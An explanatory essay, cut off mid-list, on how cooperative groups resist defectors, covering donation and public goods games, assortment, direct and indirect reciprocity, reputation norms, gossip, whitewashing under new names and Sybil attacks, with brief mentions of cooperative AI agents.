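# How cooperative groups of agents resist defectors, and whether trustworthiness can be verified in advance

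## Why do defectors threaten a cooperative group, and what can stop them?

In game theory and evolutionary biology, a cooperator is a group member who gives something up so that someone else benefits, and a defector is one who takes the benefits and contributes nothing. The terms apply to villagers who maintain a shared irrigation channel, animals that warn each other of predators, and programs that trade services over a network. In each case the group does best when everyone helps, but each member does better still by leaving the work to the others.

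The benefit of cooperation to a group does not by itself protect the group from defectors, though some biologists once thought it might. As Bergstrom (2002) recounts in *Evolution of Social Behavior*, V. C. Wynne-Edwards argued in 1962 that many animal species keep their numbers near the best level for their habitat, because a local group that conserves its food safeguards its descendants. George C. Williams replied in 1966 that the same behaviour is consistent with each animal serving its own long-run reproductive interests, or those of its close relatives. Models of cooperation therefore examine what happens within a group that contains both cooperators and defectors.

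Computer scientists also study this problem. Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020), in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, called for a field of research on cooperation among machines and people. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, catalogued the ways groups of AI agents, programs that act on their own on somebody's behalf, may fail. They listed social dilemmas, situations in which private interest is at odds with the common interest, as a source of conflict.

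### The games, with one set of numbers

The simplest model is the donation game. A donor can pay a cost c to give a recipient a larger benefit b. In what follows c is 1 and b is 3, in whatever unit matters: money, food, offspring. In the one-sided version, which *Ingroup favoritism and intergroup cooperation under indirect reciprocity based on group reputation* (2012) uses, only the donor has a choice. When both parties choose at the same moment whether to help, the donation game is a special case of the Prisoner's Dilemma, the best-known model of a social dilemma. One player's payoffs are then:

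| | The other helps | The other refuses |
|---|---|---|
| **Help** | 2 | −1 |
| **Refuse** | 3 | 0 |

Refusing earns exactly 1 more whatever the other party does. If the game happens only once, the sole Nash equilibrium (a pair of choices where neither party can do better by changing only its own) is for both to refuse, as *Evolution of direct reciprocity in group-structured populations* (2022) notes. Both then get 0, when each could have had 2 if both had helped. Other Prisoner's Dilemmas rank the outcomes in the same order, but in this one helping always lowers the helper's payoff by the same amount, c, so gains and losses simply add up.

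The public goods game extends the dilemma to a group. Each of N members can contribute at a cost of c. Each contribution produces a benefit b, which is divided equally among all N members, including the contributor. Bergstrom, who traces the game to the geneticist J. B. S. Haldane in 1932, writes the payoff as bx for a defector and bx − c for a cooperator, where x is the share of members who contribute. In a group of ten with b = 3 and c = 1, everyone gets 2 if all contribute. If one member stops contributing, x falls to 0.9, the defector gets 2.7, and the other nine get 1.7 each. The defector gains 0.7, and the others lose 2.7 in total.

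Contributors get b/N back from their own contribution, so the game is a dilemma only when b/N is less than c. With these numbers, that requires at least four members. In a pair, a contributor gets back 1.5 for every 1 spent, so even a selfish member should contribute, though a partner who gives nothing will still end up richer. The biologist D. S. Wilson called people who contribute only when their own return exceeds the cost weak altruists. Alan Grafen preferred to call the behaviour "a self-interested refusal to be spiteful".

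### How defection spreads

Defection benefits the individual, and it threatens the group because it also spreads. This spread is usually explained by replicator dynamics, in which strategies that do better than the population's average become more common and those that do worse become rarer. Strategies may be inherited genetically, or individuals may imitate whoever seems to be doing well.

Suppose 99 cooperators and one defector meet at random in the two-sided donation game. The defector gets 3 from every meeting. A cooperator gets 2 from meeting another cooperator and loses 1 from meeting the defector, averaging about 1.97. Defectors therefore multiply. If x is the share of cooperators, x changes at the rate x(1 − x) times a cooperator's payoff minus a defector's. In a large population that difference is −1 at every value of x, so the odds of cooperators to defectors shrink by a factor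 of about 2.7 in each unit of time. The share of cooperators falls from 99 per cent to 1 per cent in about nine units, and the average payoff drops from 1.98 to 0.02. Everybody ends up poorer, including the defectors, because few cooperators are left to give them anything.

A strategy invades a population when a few newcomers who use it earn more than the residents, and the population resists invasion when they earn less. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory*, John Maynard Smith introduced the standard form of this idea, the evolutionarily stable strategy, in 1972. Defectors can invade an unprotected population of cooperators, but a population of defectors resists cooperators because the first one to help loses 1 and gets nothing in return.

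Bergstrom proves a more general version. If groups form at random, and a Prisoner's Dilemma among the founders determines how many descendants each leaves, a population of defectors is the only stable outcome. Cooperation can last only if the game is not a Prisoner's Dilemma, or if cooperators are grouped with other cooperators more often than they would be by chance.

Maynard Smith's 1964 story of mice in haystacks shows how the game between cooperators and defectors can change. Two mice settle each haystack, and their descendants breed there until harvest. If one founder is timid and the other aggressive, the timid line dies out. But two timid founders produce 1 + K times as many mice as two aggressive ones. If K is below 1, the founders are in a Prisoner's Dilemma and the timid vanish. If K is above 1, a mouse whose cofounder is timid leaves more descendants by being timid too, and each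 type, once common, resists the other. The timid then take over only if they start as more than 1/K of the population.

### The assortment condition

The other way out, that cooperators get more than their share of cooperation, has an exact threshold. Suppose that a cooperator receives help with probability p and a defector with probability q. The cooperator also pays for the help it gives, so its average payoff is bp − c. The defector's is bq. The difference between them is b(p − q) − c, and cooperators do better when

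b(p − q) > c.

Assortment is the gap p − q, where p is the probability that a cooperator receives help in a meeting and q is the same probability for a defector. If help gives the recipient b = 3 and takes c = 1 from the helper, cooperation spreads only when the gap exceeds one third. If cooperators receive help in 80 per cent of their meetings and defectors in 40 per cent, cooperators average 1.4 and defectors 1.2, so cooperation spreads. If defectors receive help in 50 per cent, they average 1.5 and cooperation shrinks. Helping everyone more often doesn't give cooperators an advantage, because it raises p and q equally and leaves the gap unchanged.

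The gap goes back to Bergstrom's *The Algebra of Assortative Encounters and the Evolution of Cooperation*, which treats players as "hardwired" to cooperate or defect. Sobkowicz (2003), in *Comments on Evolution of Cooperation*, derives it step by step for the Prisoner's Dilemma. Both papers measure the gap by how often each type meets a cooperator. This is equivalent to measuring how often each type receives help if cooperators help everyone they meet, but if they help selectively, the gap has to be measured by help received. The gap may also vary with the mix of the population. Whether cooperators resist invasion depends on its size when nearly everybody cooperates, and whether they can get started depends on its size when cooperators are rare.

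Assortment arises naturally in families. Under Hamilton's rule, which William Hamilton published in 1964, selection favours helping a relative when br > c, where r is the degree of relatedness. Bergstrom shows that under simple inheritance r is the assortment between the two relatives. It is one half for full siblings and one quarter for half siblings, so with the numbers used here, selection favours helping a full sibling (1.5 against 1) but not a half sibling (0.75 against 1). Assortment can also arise among neighbours. In a model by Bergstrom and Oded Stark, farmers around a lake play the Prisoner's Dilemma with their two neighbours, and each son copies the most successful farmer among his father and the farmers next door. Cooperation persists in this model wherever cooperators are in runs of three or more and defectors are in runs of two or more.

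This kind of structural assortment needs kin or fixed neighbours. *Positive negative selective assortment* contrasts it with selective assortment, in which a player meets several possible partners, observes their strategies or some reliable proxy, and picks one. Unrelated agents without fixed neighbours have to rely on selective assortment, and therefore on information about one another.

### Repeated play, and why strangers defeat it

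The cheapest information is one's own experience with a partner. Direct reciprocity is help in return for help from the same party, and it needs repeated meetings. Say that two partners meet again after each round with probability w, so that they play 1/(1 − w) rounds on average. Each starts by helping and stops for good after the other's first defection. If both keep helping, each earns (b − c)/(1 − w) in all. A partner who defects in the first round gets b once and nothing afterwards. Helping is at least as good when

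(b − c)/(1 − w) ≥ b, which simplifies to w ≥ c/b.

Here the threshold is a one-third chance of another round. If the chance is one half, the partners expect two rounds, and a loyal partner can expect to earn 4, compared with 3 for a cheat. If the chance is one fifth, they expect 1.25 rounds, and a loyal partner can expect only 2.5. The comparison is the same in any later round because the expected number of remaining rounds doesn't change.

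This is the assortment condition in another dress. A reciprocator receives help in every round and a defector only in the first, which is a share 1 − w of the expected rounds. The gap between them is w. (At exactly c/b the two do equally well, so resisting invasion takes slightly more.)

Reciprocators still have to get established, and a lone reciprocator among defectors loses 1 in each new partnership. When w is 0.9 and pairing is random, reciprocators out-earn defectors once they make up more than one eighteenth of the population, so a small cluster may be enough.

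Cooperation can still collapse after a group clears the threshold. *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas* (Nowak, 2026) simulated populations whose members play endlessly repeated games in pairs, tend to copy members with higher payoffs, and occasionally switch to a random strategy. When the cost of helping was 95 per cent of the benefit, populations swung between cooperation and defection. Cooperation usually collapsed because reciprocators drifted towards helping unconditionally, which defectors could exploit. Yet with strong selection and between 0.5 and 5 per cent of members switching at random at each step, populations of 1,000 spent nearly all their time cooperating, because the new strategies kept the population varied and slowed the drift. Populations of 100 cooperated much less.

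That result concerns many pairs that each stay together. *Small groups and long memories promote cooperation* distinguishes the size of the population from the number of players in each game. A larger population tends to make robust cooperation easier to evolve in two-player games, while more players in one game make it harder. Cooperation is hardest in large groups of strangers. In a group of 32 whose members pair up at random each round, the next partner is the same as the last about 3 times in 100, so a defector can exploit many partners before any of them can retaliate.

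In theory, a general norm of mutual support could hold a group of strangers together. Bigoni, Camera and Casari tested this in *Partners or Strangers?* (2019) by letting people choose between fixed partnerships and larger groups of strangers, where they could earn more. Participants were reluctant to join the larger groups, and when they did, cooperation collapsed and efficiency fell far below that of the partnerships. Efficiency recovered only where a stable form of money emerged among the players.

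In a public goods game, a member who stops contributing to retaliate against a free rider hurts the other contributors just as much. *Large scale and information effects on cooperation in public good games* gives this as the reason cooperation declines over time in groups of three or more. In *Think global, act local*, Hauser, Hendriks and colleagues (2016) avoided this problem by having each person play a Prisoner's Dilemma with two neighbours after every round of the public goods game. Their groups averaged 39 participants. People helped a neighbour less in the Prisoner's Dilemma if that neighbour had contributed little to the common pot, and low contributors whose neighbours both refused to help them then gave more to the pot.

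### What each defence changes

The neighbours in that experiment knew who had held back and could direct their response at that person. A large group without such side games needs other ways to respond to individual defectors, and these differ in what they change and when they act.

Reputation changes whom members help. A member who hears that a stranger has refused to help others can refuse to help that stranger. This is called indirect reciprocity, and it lowers q at each new meeting. Punishment comes after the defection and lowers the defector's payoff directly. If a defector's expected loss from punishment is s, cooperators do better when b(p − q) + s > c. This requires s to be above 1 if everyone receives the same help, but only above 0.4 if p − q is already 0.2. The formula leaves out the punisher's own loss, which can be large.

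Verification before admission acts earliest, by changing who is in the group. In Bergstrom's ideal case, groups can restrict entry and everyone's type is visible, so cooperators admit only cooperators, the gap is 1, and defectors can exploit only each other. Actual screening tests candidates and turns away those who fail, but it relies on imperfect signs, so the gap falls between 0 and 1.

### Conduct and disposition

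Reputation and punishment respond to observed acts, whereas a test before admission tries to measure disposition, a lasting tendency to act in a certain way across situations. This difference doesn't matter if players are hardwired to cooperate or defect, because a single move permanently reveals a player's type. Sobkowicz, following Bergstrom, lets a player's label come from a partial reputation, behavioural cues or a psychological test, and uses the same algebra for all three, even though a reputation is evidence of past conduct and a psychological test is meant to be evidence of disposition.

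A player that cares only about its own payoff will help its partner when the chance of another round is one in two, because helping has an expected payoff of 4 and cheating has 3. When the chance is one in five, it will cheat. Its spotless record in long partnerships is therefore poor evidence of what it will do in a short one. Members with equally good records can also differ in whether they tolerate defection. Unconditional helpers and reciprocators can't be told apart by watching a group in which nobody defects, yet the group's resistance to its first defector depends on how many reciprocators it has. Nowak's populations drifted from reciprocators to unconditional helpers.

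Disposition also matters for AI agents, though it may be harder to pin down. Hammond and colleagues consider cooperative dispositions a promising direction for research on preventing conflict, but warn that competition may select for undesirable ones. Customers could do some of that selecting. *Cooperative Agents*, a course page from the Cooperative AI Foundation, suggests that most people and companies would prefer an assistant that protects their own interests to one that always puts the common good first. According to the same page, how to formally define a cooperative agent is still an open research question. The page also distinguishes static agents, which stop learning before deployment, from agents that keep learning afterwards. A static agent will at least be the same agent when it makes a deal as when it was tested, while one that keeps learning may have changed, and a partner that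 understands how it learns can choose moves that change it.

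## How does reputation keep defectors from being helped?

Under indirect reciprocity, the return for helping someone comes from third parties who know about it. The biologist Richard Alexander, who coined the term, thought that human moral systems were systems of indirect reciprocity, in which everyone in a group continually assesses everyone else.

### Image scoring

Nowak and Sigmund (1998), in *Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity by Image Scoring / The Dynamics of Indirect Reciprocity*, built the model that most later work starts from. The model repeatedly picks a donor and a recipient at random from a population of 100. Every member has an image score, which starts at 0, rises by one when the member helps and falls by one when it refuses. A strategy is a number k, and a member with that strategy helps anyone whose score is at least k. A very low k therefore means helping everybody, and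 a k above the highest possible score means helping nobody. After 125 pairings, an average of 2.5 interactions per member, the members leave offspring in proportion to their earnings. When recipients gained ten times what donors gave up, one population settled entirely on k = 0, the strictest strategy that still helps a newcomer, after 166 generations. Direct reciprocity played no part, since two members hardly ever met twice.

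How well informed do the members have to be? For this Nowak and Sigmund used a simpler version, in which a record shows only what a member did on its last turn as donor. Let q now stand for the chance that a donor knows the recipient's record (and no longer for a defector's chance of getting help). Discriminators help anyone with a good record and anyone whose record they don't know. Among discriminators, another discriminator always gets help. A defector with a bad record gets it only from donors who don't know the record, which happens in a share 1 − q of its meetings. The gap between the two is q, and the assortment condition becomes

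qb > c.

With b = 3 and c = 1, discriminators do better than defectors only if donors know the recipient's record in more than a third of meetings. If donors know it half the time, a defector gets an average of 1.5 per turn as recipient. A discriminator gets 3 and loses 1 when it helps in its turn as donor, for a net 2. If donors know the record only one time in five, the defector averages 2.4, which is more than the discriminator's 2.

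Clearing that threshold isn't enough, because a defector starts with a clean record and keeps it until its first turn as donor. When Nowak and Sigmund accounted for this, they found that the average number of rounds must exceed (bq + c)/(bq − c). With the same b and c, that means 2 rounds if everyone knows every record, 5 if q is one half, and 11 if q is 0.4. A defector who can shed its record by taking a new name can also exploit discriminators' trust in unknown partners. Discriminators can't simply drop that trust, because those who trust unknown partners out-compete those who don't wherever the system works at all.

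Information about reputation is harder to get in large groups. In another set of simulations, about ten onlookers saw each interaction, whatever the population size. Cooperative strategies made up 90 per cent of a population of 20, 47 per cent of a population of 50 and 18 per cent of a population of 100.

### The price of refusing

Image scoring has a flaw that Nowak and Sigmund themselves pointed out: a member who refuses to help a defector lowers its own score. Glynatsi, Hilbe and Murase (2025) show how to calculate this loss in *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise*. If everybody agrees about everybody's record, and a verdict doesn't depend on the donor's own past, a good record is worth exactly b, the benefit of being helped once. This is because the record lasts until the member's next turn as donor, and on average the member has one turn as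 recipient before then. If b is 3 and helping takes 1 from the donor, a member who refuses to help a defector saves 1 but loses a record worth 3, so a self-interested member will help the defector.

Members who help everyone are therefore under no pressure to stop, and they let defectors back in, as they do under direct reciprocity. When Nowak and Sigmund allowed occasional random changes of strategy, their populations cycled endlessly from discriminators to unconditional helpers to defectors and back. With b = 3, c = 1, full information and an average of ten rounds, their formula implies that a mixture of discriminators and unconditional helpers keeps defectors out only while discriminators make up more than about 41 per cent of it.

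Another approach tested let members with a low score help indiscriminately until they had repaired it. In one version, 70 per cent of interactions were cooperative, but the most common single strategy was unconditional defection, sustained by the indiscriminate help.

### Judging the reason for a refusal

The economist Robert Sugden had already described a different kind of record in 1986, which he called standing. A member loses good standing by refusing someone who deserves help, and keeps it when refusing someone who doesn't. Observers therefore need to know whom the donor refused as well as what the donor did. Murase and Hilbe (2024), in *Indirect reciprocity under opinion synchronization*, set out the best-known rules side by side. Each entry in this table is the donor's new reputation:

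| | Helps a good recipient | Refuses a good recipient | Helps a bad recipient | Refuses a bad recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Image scoring** | Good | Bad | Good | Bad |
| **Simple standing** | Good | Bad | Good | Good |
| **Stern judging** | Good | Bad | Bad | Good |
| **Shunning** | Good | Bad | Bad | Bad |

Suppose five people all start with good reputations and see every encounter. Dirk refuses to help Ann, which gives him a bad reputation under every rule. Ben then meets Dirk and refuses to help him. Observers who use image scoring now consider Ben bad, so Clara refuses to help Ben and gets a bad reputation too. Emil refuses Clara for the same reason. After these four encounters, four of the five people have bad reputations, although only Dirk did anything wrong.

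Under simple standing, Ben stays in good standing when he refuses to help Dirk. Clara then helps Ben, Emil helps Clara, and only Dirk is in bad standing. He can regain good standing by helping Ann or any other member in good standing the next time he is asked.

Stern judging and simple standing give the same verdicts on this chain. They would differ if Ben helped Dirk, which would make Ben good under simple standing but bad under stern judging. The unconditional helpers who undermine image scoring therefore lose their good name under stern judging whenever they help a defector.

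In *How Should We Define Goodness?* (2004), Hisashi Ohtsuki and Yoh Iwasa searched exhaustively for other rules that work. Each rule judges a donor good or bad based on the donor's previous reputation, the recipient's reputation and the donor's act, which together make eight possible cases. A norm combines such a rule with a plan of action for each of the four combinations of a member's own reputation and the recipient's, so there are 2⁸ × 2⁴ = 4,096 norms. Ohtsuki and Iwasa assumed that everybody follows the same norm and agrees on all reputations, allowed for occasional errors, and looked for norms under which cooperation stays high and no other plan of action can invade. Only eight passed, according to *Exploring norms indispensable for both emergence and maintenance of cooperation in indirect reciprocity*, and researchers call them the leading eight.

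Glynatsi and colleagues list four features that all eight share. Good members help each other and stay good. Anyone who refuses to help a good member becomes bad. A good member may refuse a bad one without penalty, and a bad member can regain its reputation by helping a good one. The eight differ in whether a good member may help a bad one (two options) and in how observers judge a bad member's conduct towards another bad member (four options). Simple standing and stern judging are among the eight, but image scoring and shunning fail because they penalise justified refusals. Glynatsi and colleagues also derive the same eight algebraically, along with sixteen more that are stable only if b is more than twice c.

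People reportedly behave mostly in line with the four features. The evidence is mixed, though, on whether they see justified punishment as justified, and the whole repair depends on their doing so.

### When members disagree

In Ohtsuki and Iwasa's search, every member had the same opinion of Dirk. Suppose instead that Emil mistakenly thinks Dirk helped Ann in the first encounter. When Ben refuses Dirk, Emil thinks Ben has refused a good man and marks him as bad. Emil later refuses Ben, and everyone who thinks well of Ben marks Emil as bad, so one misperception has damaged the reputations of two people who followed the rule.

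Hilbe, Schmid and colleagues (2018), in *Indirect reciprocity with private, noisy, and incomplete information*, studied how far such damage goes. They gave every member a private list of opinions and had each of the leading eight norms compete with members who always help and members who never do. Their main simulations had 50 members, and help gave the recipient five times what the helper gave up. Each onlooker had a 90 per cent chance of seeing an interaction and a 5 per cent chance of misreading what they saw. Four of the eight norms, including simple standing and stern judging, made up less than 1 per cent of the population over the long run. Under these four, a bad member earns a good name by refusing to help another bad member, so defectors could restore their reputations by refusing each other. When defectors made up a third of the population, followers of these norms judged them good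 between 31 and 50 per cent of the time.

The best performer was a stricter variant called consistent standing, under which two members with bad reputations should help each other when they meet. It made up 89 per cent of the population, but average cooperation rarely rose above 65 per cent because new errors occurred before the group had recovered from old ones.

Stern judging did worst of all because it turns every disagreement about a recipient into a disagreement about the donor, whatever the donor does (see the table). When two observers disagree about a recipient and the donor helps, the observer who thinks the recipient is good judges the donor good, and the other judges the donor bad. If the donor refuses, these verdicts are reversed. In the simulations, followers of stern judging ended up sorting people into good and bad at random. Under simple standing, the two observers agree about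 the donor whenever the donor helps.

Murase and Hilbe proved that no cooperative norm is evolutionarily stable if members' opinions are statistically independent. In that case, a donor's bad opinion of a recipient gives no information about what an onlooker thinks, so refusing that recipient is as likely to offend the onlooker as refusing anyone else. A mutant therefore does best by helping everyone or no one, depending on whether the reward for helping exceeds what the donor gives up. The proof covers populations in which a single norm meets a single rival. It leaves open whether a mixture of norms could be stable, and earlier models did find discriminators and unconditional helpers together resisting defectors.

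Partial agreement helps, within limits. If everyone sees every act and errors are rare, simple standing is stable when b lies between c and 2c, which excludes the running example of b = 3 and c = 1. The upper limit arises because nearly everybody in such a population is good, so a donor's bad opinion of a recipient is often a mistake, and a given onlooker disagrees with it about half the time. In the running example, refusing to help such a recipient saves the donor 1 but loses 1.5, half the value of a good name. Donors therefore do better by helping everyone, which leaves the population open to defectors.

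### Bringing opinions together

Gossip is the usual answer to disagreement, but for a long time modellers simply assumed that it worked. Kawakatsu, Kessinger and Plotkin (2023), in *A mechanistic model of gossip, reputations, and cooperation*, modelled the process itself. Members first form private opinions from what they have seen. Then comes a spell of gossip in which, round after round, each member asks a random peer about some person and adopts the peer's view. The amount of gossip, τ, is the number of such rounds divided by the size of the population. If h is the share of opinions that are good, and h_G is the chance that one member thinks well of a person given that another does, then

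1 − h_G = (1 − h) exp(−τ).

For stern judging with b = 3, c = 1 and 2 per cent of assessments wrong, the critical value of τ is about 0.20, or about 20 rounds of gossip about each person in a group of 100. That much gossip makes stern judging stable, but it still works poorly because members consider only 60 per cent of the others good and help only those. Five times as much gossip raises the figure to 94 per cent.

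The same result can come from a single source that many people consult. Kawakatsu and colleagues showed that gossip from a single source and gossip among peers are mathematically equivalent once the parameters are converted. Two members are sure to agree if both have consulted the source, so if 42 per cent of observers consult it, about 18 per cent of pairs agree for that reason. This matches τ = 0.20, or twenty rounds of talk among peers. Bias in either form of gossip may help or harm cooperation, depending on its direction and size.

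At the far end is a public institution whose verdict everybody adopts. *The evolution of indirect reciprocity under action and assessment generosity* describes the assumption behind the leading eight in just these terms, as a central authority that assigns each reputation. Such an authority can afford a fair number of errors, because they at least mislead everyone in the same way. Glynatsi and colleagues give the condition for simple standing and stern judging as

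b/c > 1 / [(1 − 2μ)(1 − μₑ)(1 − ε)],

where μ is the chance of a wrong verdict, μₑ the chance that intended help fails, and ε the chance that a refusal passes for help. With all three at 10 per cent, help has to be worth only 1.54 times its cost.

*Evolution of social norms for moral judgment* (2022) models a population split into gossip circles, each with its own shared opinions. Under stern judging and shunning, adding circles soon lowered average reputations so far that defectors could invade. Simple standing resisted defectors with any number of circles (for b = 2 and c = 1). Stern judging could be sustained across more circles when members dealt mostly with their own.

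Pires and Santos (2025), in *Artificial Agents Mitigate the Punishment Dilemma of Indirect Reciprocity*, examined whether machines could supply the missing agreement. The dilemma is that punishing a defector looks like plain defection to anyone who thinks well of the defector. They added artificial agents with a fixed strategy and one shared set of opinions to an adapting population that represents people. Observers judged these agents only by what they did, ignoring whom they did it to. A small share of interactions with the agents was enough for justified refusals to be widely recognised and for cooperation to rise under most of the norms. The result comes from a mathematical model with no human participants, and it assumes that the agents coordinate perfectly.

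A group can also make its opinions less sensitive to single events. Schmid, Ekbatani and colleagues (2023), in *Quantitative assessment can stabilize indirect reciprocity under imperfect information*, kept the leading eight norms but replaced the good or bad label with a score, say from −5 to 5, which rises or falls by one with each verdict. Anyone at 0 or above counts as good, so one misread act that takes a member from 5 to 4 changes nobody's behaviour. Under four of the eight norms, cooperation then stayed well above 75 per cent even when observers misread one act in ten. The time a group needs to recover from a single disagreement grew only in proportion to its size, whereas it can grow faster than that with plain labels. However, a member at 5 can refuse five deserving recipients in a row and still count as good. Lab Manager reported a related rule from Kawakatsu, Plotkin and their colleagues,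 called "look twice, forgive once", in which observers consider several of a person's acts and overlook some of the bad ones.

### Reputation in groups

In a public goods game a member has no single recipient to help or refuse. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions*, repeated the search for stable norms with three players in each game and public reputations. They found 128 norms that kept cooperation above 90 per cent of its maximum and remained stable when contributions grew by only a tenth before being shared out. The authors sum up what the 128 have in common as "all good, help; one bad, halt". Good members contribute if all their co-players are good, and hold back if exactly one is bad. For pairs the rule reduces to the leading eight. (Language models asked to judge reputations followed it only in part.)

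A rule this strict becomes harder to satisfy as groups grow. If a tenth of the population is bad, a good member has only good co-players in 81 per cent of three-player games and 39 per cent of ten-player games. Wei and colleagues checked groups of three and four. *Indirect reciprocity in the public goods game with collective reputations* uses a different set-up, in which members respond to one reputation for the whole group. A moderate standard sustained cooperation best in that set-up.

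Groups can also fail to recover from a loss of good reputations when pairs would. With two players and public reputations, the share of members with good reputations returns to the same level wherever it starts. In larger groups, under 12 of Wei and colleagues' 128 norms, it can settle at either of two levels, one where most members are good and one where nearly all are bad. If errors or an earlier wave of defectors push the share below a tipping point between the two, it keeps falling, because bad members have very few chances to redeem themselves.

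### Cooperation without any records

In *Social Norms and Community Enforcement* (1992), the economist Michihiro Kandori studied whether strangers can cooperate when they have no records, can't recognise one another and see only their own meetings. A victim can't single out the culprit later, but can refuse to help whoever comes next. Under Kandori's contagious strategy, each agent helps everyone until somebody refuses to help them, and from then on refuses everyone. The refusals spread from victim to victim and eventually reach the defector who started them.

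In a group of 32 that pairs up at random, the number of members who refuse to help goes from one to two in the first round and nearly doubles in each of the next few. By the fifth round more than half the group refuses, and after eight rounds hardly anyone helps. With b = 3 and c = 1, the first defector collects about 14 or 15 during this collapse. A loyal member of an intact group earns that much in under eight rounds, so a defector ends up worse off if the group was likely to last much longer than that.

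The threat also has to be credible. A member who has just been refused help for the first time might prefer to keep helping others, to slow the collapse and benefit from the remaining cooperation. Kandori's result therefore holds only if players are patient and those who keep helping defectors lose enough by it.

Accidents set off the same collapse. If intended help fails one time in a hundred, a group of 32 in which everyone acts in every round will have its first failure within four rounds on average. The member who wasn't helped can't tell an accident from a defection, and no one can call off the response. With public standing, the same accident would give one member one bad mark, which they could remove by helping at the next opportunity.

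Glenn Ellison showed in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Anonymous Random Matching* (1994) that contagion needn't be so fragile. In his main version, all members observe a public random signal, and everyone starts helping again at the same time when it takes certain values. Punishment then lasts long enough to deter defectors but not forever, and the group stays close to full efficiency despite a little noise. The members still know nothing about each other, but they need a signal that reaches all of them at once. People left to themselves seem to find this kind of enforcement hard. The money that helped the strangers cooperate in Bigoni, Camera and Casari's experiment serves partly as a record, because members have to earn it before they can pay for help.

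## What stops a defector from returning under a new name?

A member who refuses to help a deserving recipient normally loses more in reputation than it saves. But reputations are attached to names, so if members can freely take new ones and newcomers count as good, that loss disappears and refusing is always the better choice. Fines and expulsion also stop deterring defectors, because an expelled member can return the next day under a new name. Friedman, Resnick and Sami (2011) call this whitewashing.

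The internet made it easy to return under a new name. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) retells the case of a woman who pretended to have an eating disorder to win sympathy in an online support group. When the members found out, she moved to a group for survivors of sexual abuse, and after that group banished her, she joined another.

### What free names cost

Friedman and Resnick's model pairs members at random in each round for a donation game, in which helping gives the partner b = 2 and takes c = 1 from the helper. After each round, a fixed share of members leaves and the same number of newcomers replaces them. Everyone can look up the whole history of any name, but nobody can see who is using it. If names are permanent, full cooperation is stable as long as no more than half the members leave each round. Members refuse to help anyone who misbehaved in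 the previous round and help everybody else, including newcomers. If members can change names freely, a defector can avoid refusal by taking a new name each round, and so gets 2 per round while a loyal member gets 1.

In theory, the group could threaten to stop all cooperation permanently after a single defection. This works even when members can change names at will, because nobody needs to know who defected. But as with Kandori's contagion, one mistake, or one member who enjoys disrupting the group, can end cooperation for everyone.

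In a sturdier arrangement, newcomers help the veterans they meet, but veterans sometimes refuse to help back, just often enough that a defector gains nothing by returning under a new name. If one member in ten leaves each round, veterans have to refuse newcomers about 58 per cent of the time. A newcomer's average payoff is then −0.05 in the first round, compared with 1.06 for a veteran. A veteran who cheats gains 1 immediately but, if still there in the next round, loses 1.11 by starting again as a newcomer. The chance of still being there is 90 per cent, so the expected loss is about 1, which cancels the gain.

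Dues reduce the group's total payoff, since each refusal takes 2 from the newcomer and gives the veteran only 1. With one member in ten leaving, the loss is about 5 per cent of what full cooperation would yield, and with one in four leaving it is about 14 per cent. Friedman and Resnick proved that no equilibrium does noticeably better in a large population whose members make occasional mistakes. Veterans must do well enough compared with newcomers that nobody wants to start again, and taking from newcomers is the least wasteful way to create that difference. Honest newcomers therefore lose out because defectors could return under new names. When people traded cards for the game Magic online, for instance, the trader without a reputation had to mail a card first and hope to receive the other's in return.

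### Charging for a name

An explicit entry fee has the same effect. With b = 3 and c = 1 again, and one member in ten leaving after each round, a loyal member earns 2 a round, or 20 over an average stay. Cheating raises one round's earnings to 3, a gain of 1. The cheat has a 90% chance of still being there in the next round and needing a new name, so a fee of F costs it 0.9F on average. Cheating is therefore unprofitable once F exceeds 1.11.

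A raider who joins, cheats once and leaves for good is harder to deter, because it collects 3 and pays for only one name. The fee must exceed 3 to keep raiders out. At 3.50, a raider loses 0.50, while a loyal member still gains 16.50 after the fee.

An entry fee is hard to set because members differ in how long they stay and how wealthy they are. An honest visitor who expects to stay for one round would earn 2 and won't pay 3.50. In an example from Friedman and Resnick, wealthy members care about money only a hundredth as much as others do. With the numbers used here, stopping the wealthy from cheating and re-registering would take a fee of 111 instead of 1.11, and an ordinary member who expects to earn 20 would never join.

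Friedman and Resnick propose a name that each person can obtain only once for a given community. In their carbon-paper analogy, the applicant writes her new name on a letter, seals it in an envelope with a carbon sheet, and signs the outside with her real name. An intermediary checks that she hasn't applied before and signs the envelope unopened, and the carbon copies the intermediary's signature onto the letter. She can show the letter to the group as proof that she hasn't applied before, and even the intermediary can't tell from it who she is. (Software does this with a blind signature, in which a random multiplier replaces the envelope.) If members refuse to help anyone without such a letter, nobody gains by starting again and newcomers needn't pay dues. But somebody still has to establish that each applicant is a different person.

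### One party with many names

A defector can also use many names at once. Suppose ten honest members each give a defector one star out of five. The defector then registers thirty more names and uses each one to give itself five stars, which raises its average to four. If the group votes on whether to expel it, the defector can use the same names to outvote the ten honest members. Requiring a larger majority would only change how many names it needs.

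In *The Sybil Attack* (2002), which gave this manoeuvre its name, Douceur asked whether the members of a computer network could detect it without an authority to vouch for each name. The only direct evidence that two names belong to two machines is a task that one machine couldn't do alone, such as solving two hard puzzles within a short time. But a machine with fifty times the power of the weakest honest member can solve fifty puzzles in that time and keep fifty names. If the tests don't all happen at once, it can pass them one after another and keep as many names as it likes.

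Letting accepted members vouch for new ones doesn't stop an attacker from acquiring many names. If ten vouchers are enough, an attacker with ten accepted names can vouch for any number of others. And if honest members run their tests at different times, an attacker with even a weak machine can pass the tests of each group of ten under a different name. In a network of 1,000 honest members, the attacker can get 100 names this way, each vouched for by ten honest members.

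Douceur concluded that a large network can't prevent Sybil attacks without a central authority, and that designers often rely on one without noticing. A system that tells machines apart by their internet addresses depends on the body that allocates the addresses, and one that uses keys built into the hardware depends on the company that provides them. According to *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack*, the authority in practice has to check manually or in person that nobody has two identities, and must also find and cancel stolen ones.

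### Weighting ratings by trust

If counting every rating equally is hopeless, a group can give more weight to ratings from members it trusts. Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina, in *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks*, worked out how to do this for file-sharing networks, where some members were passing off decoys as real files. The calculation runs as follows:

1. Each member i counts its good downloads from each member j and subtracts the bad ones.
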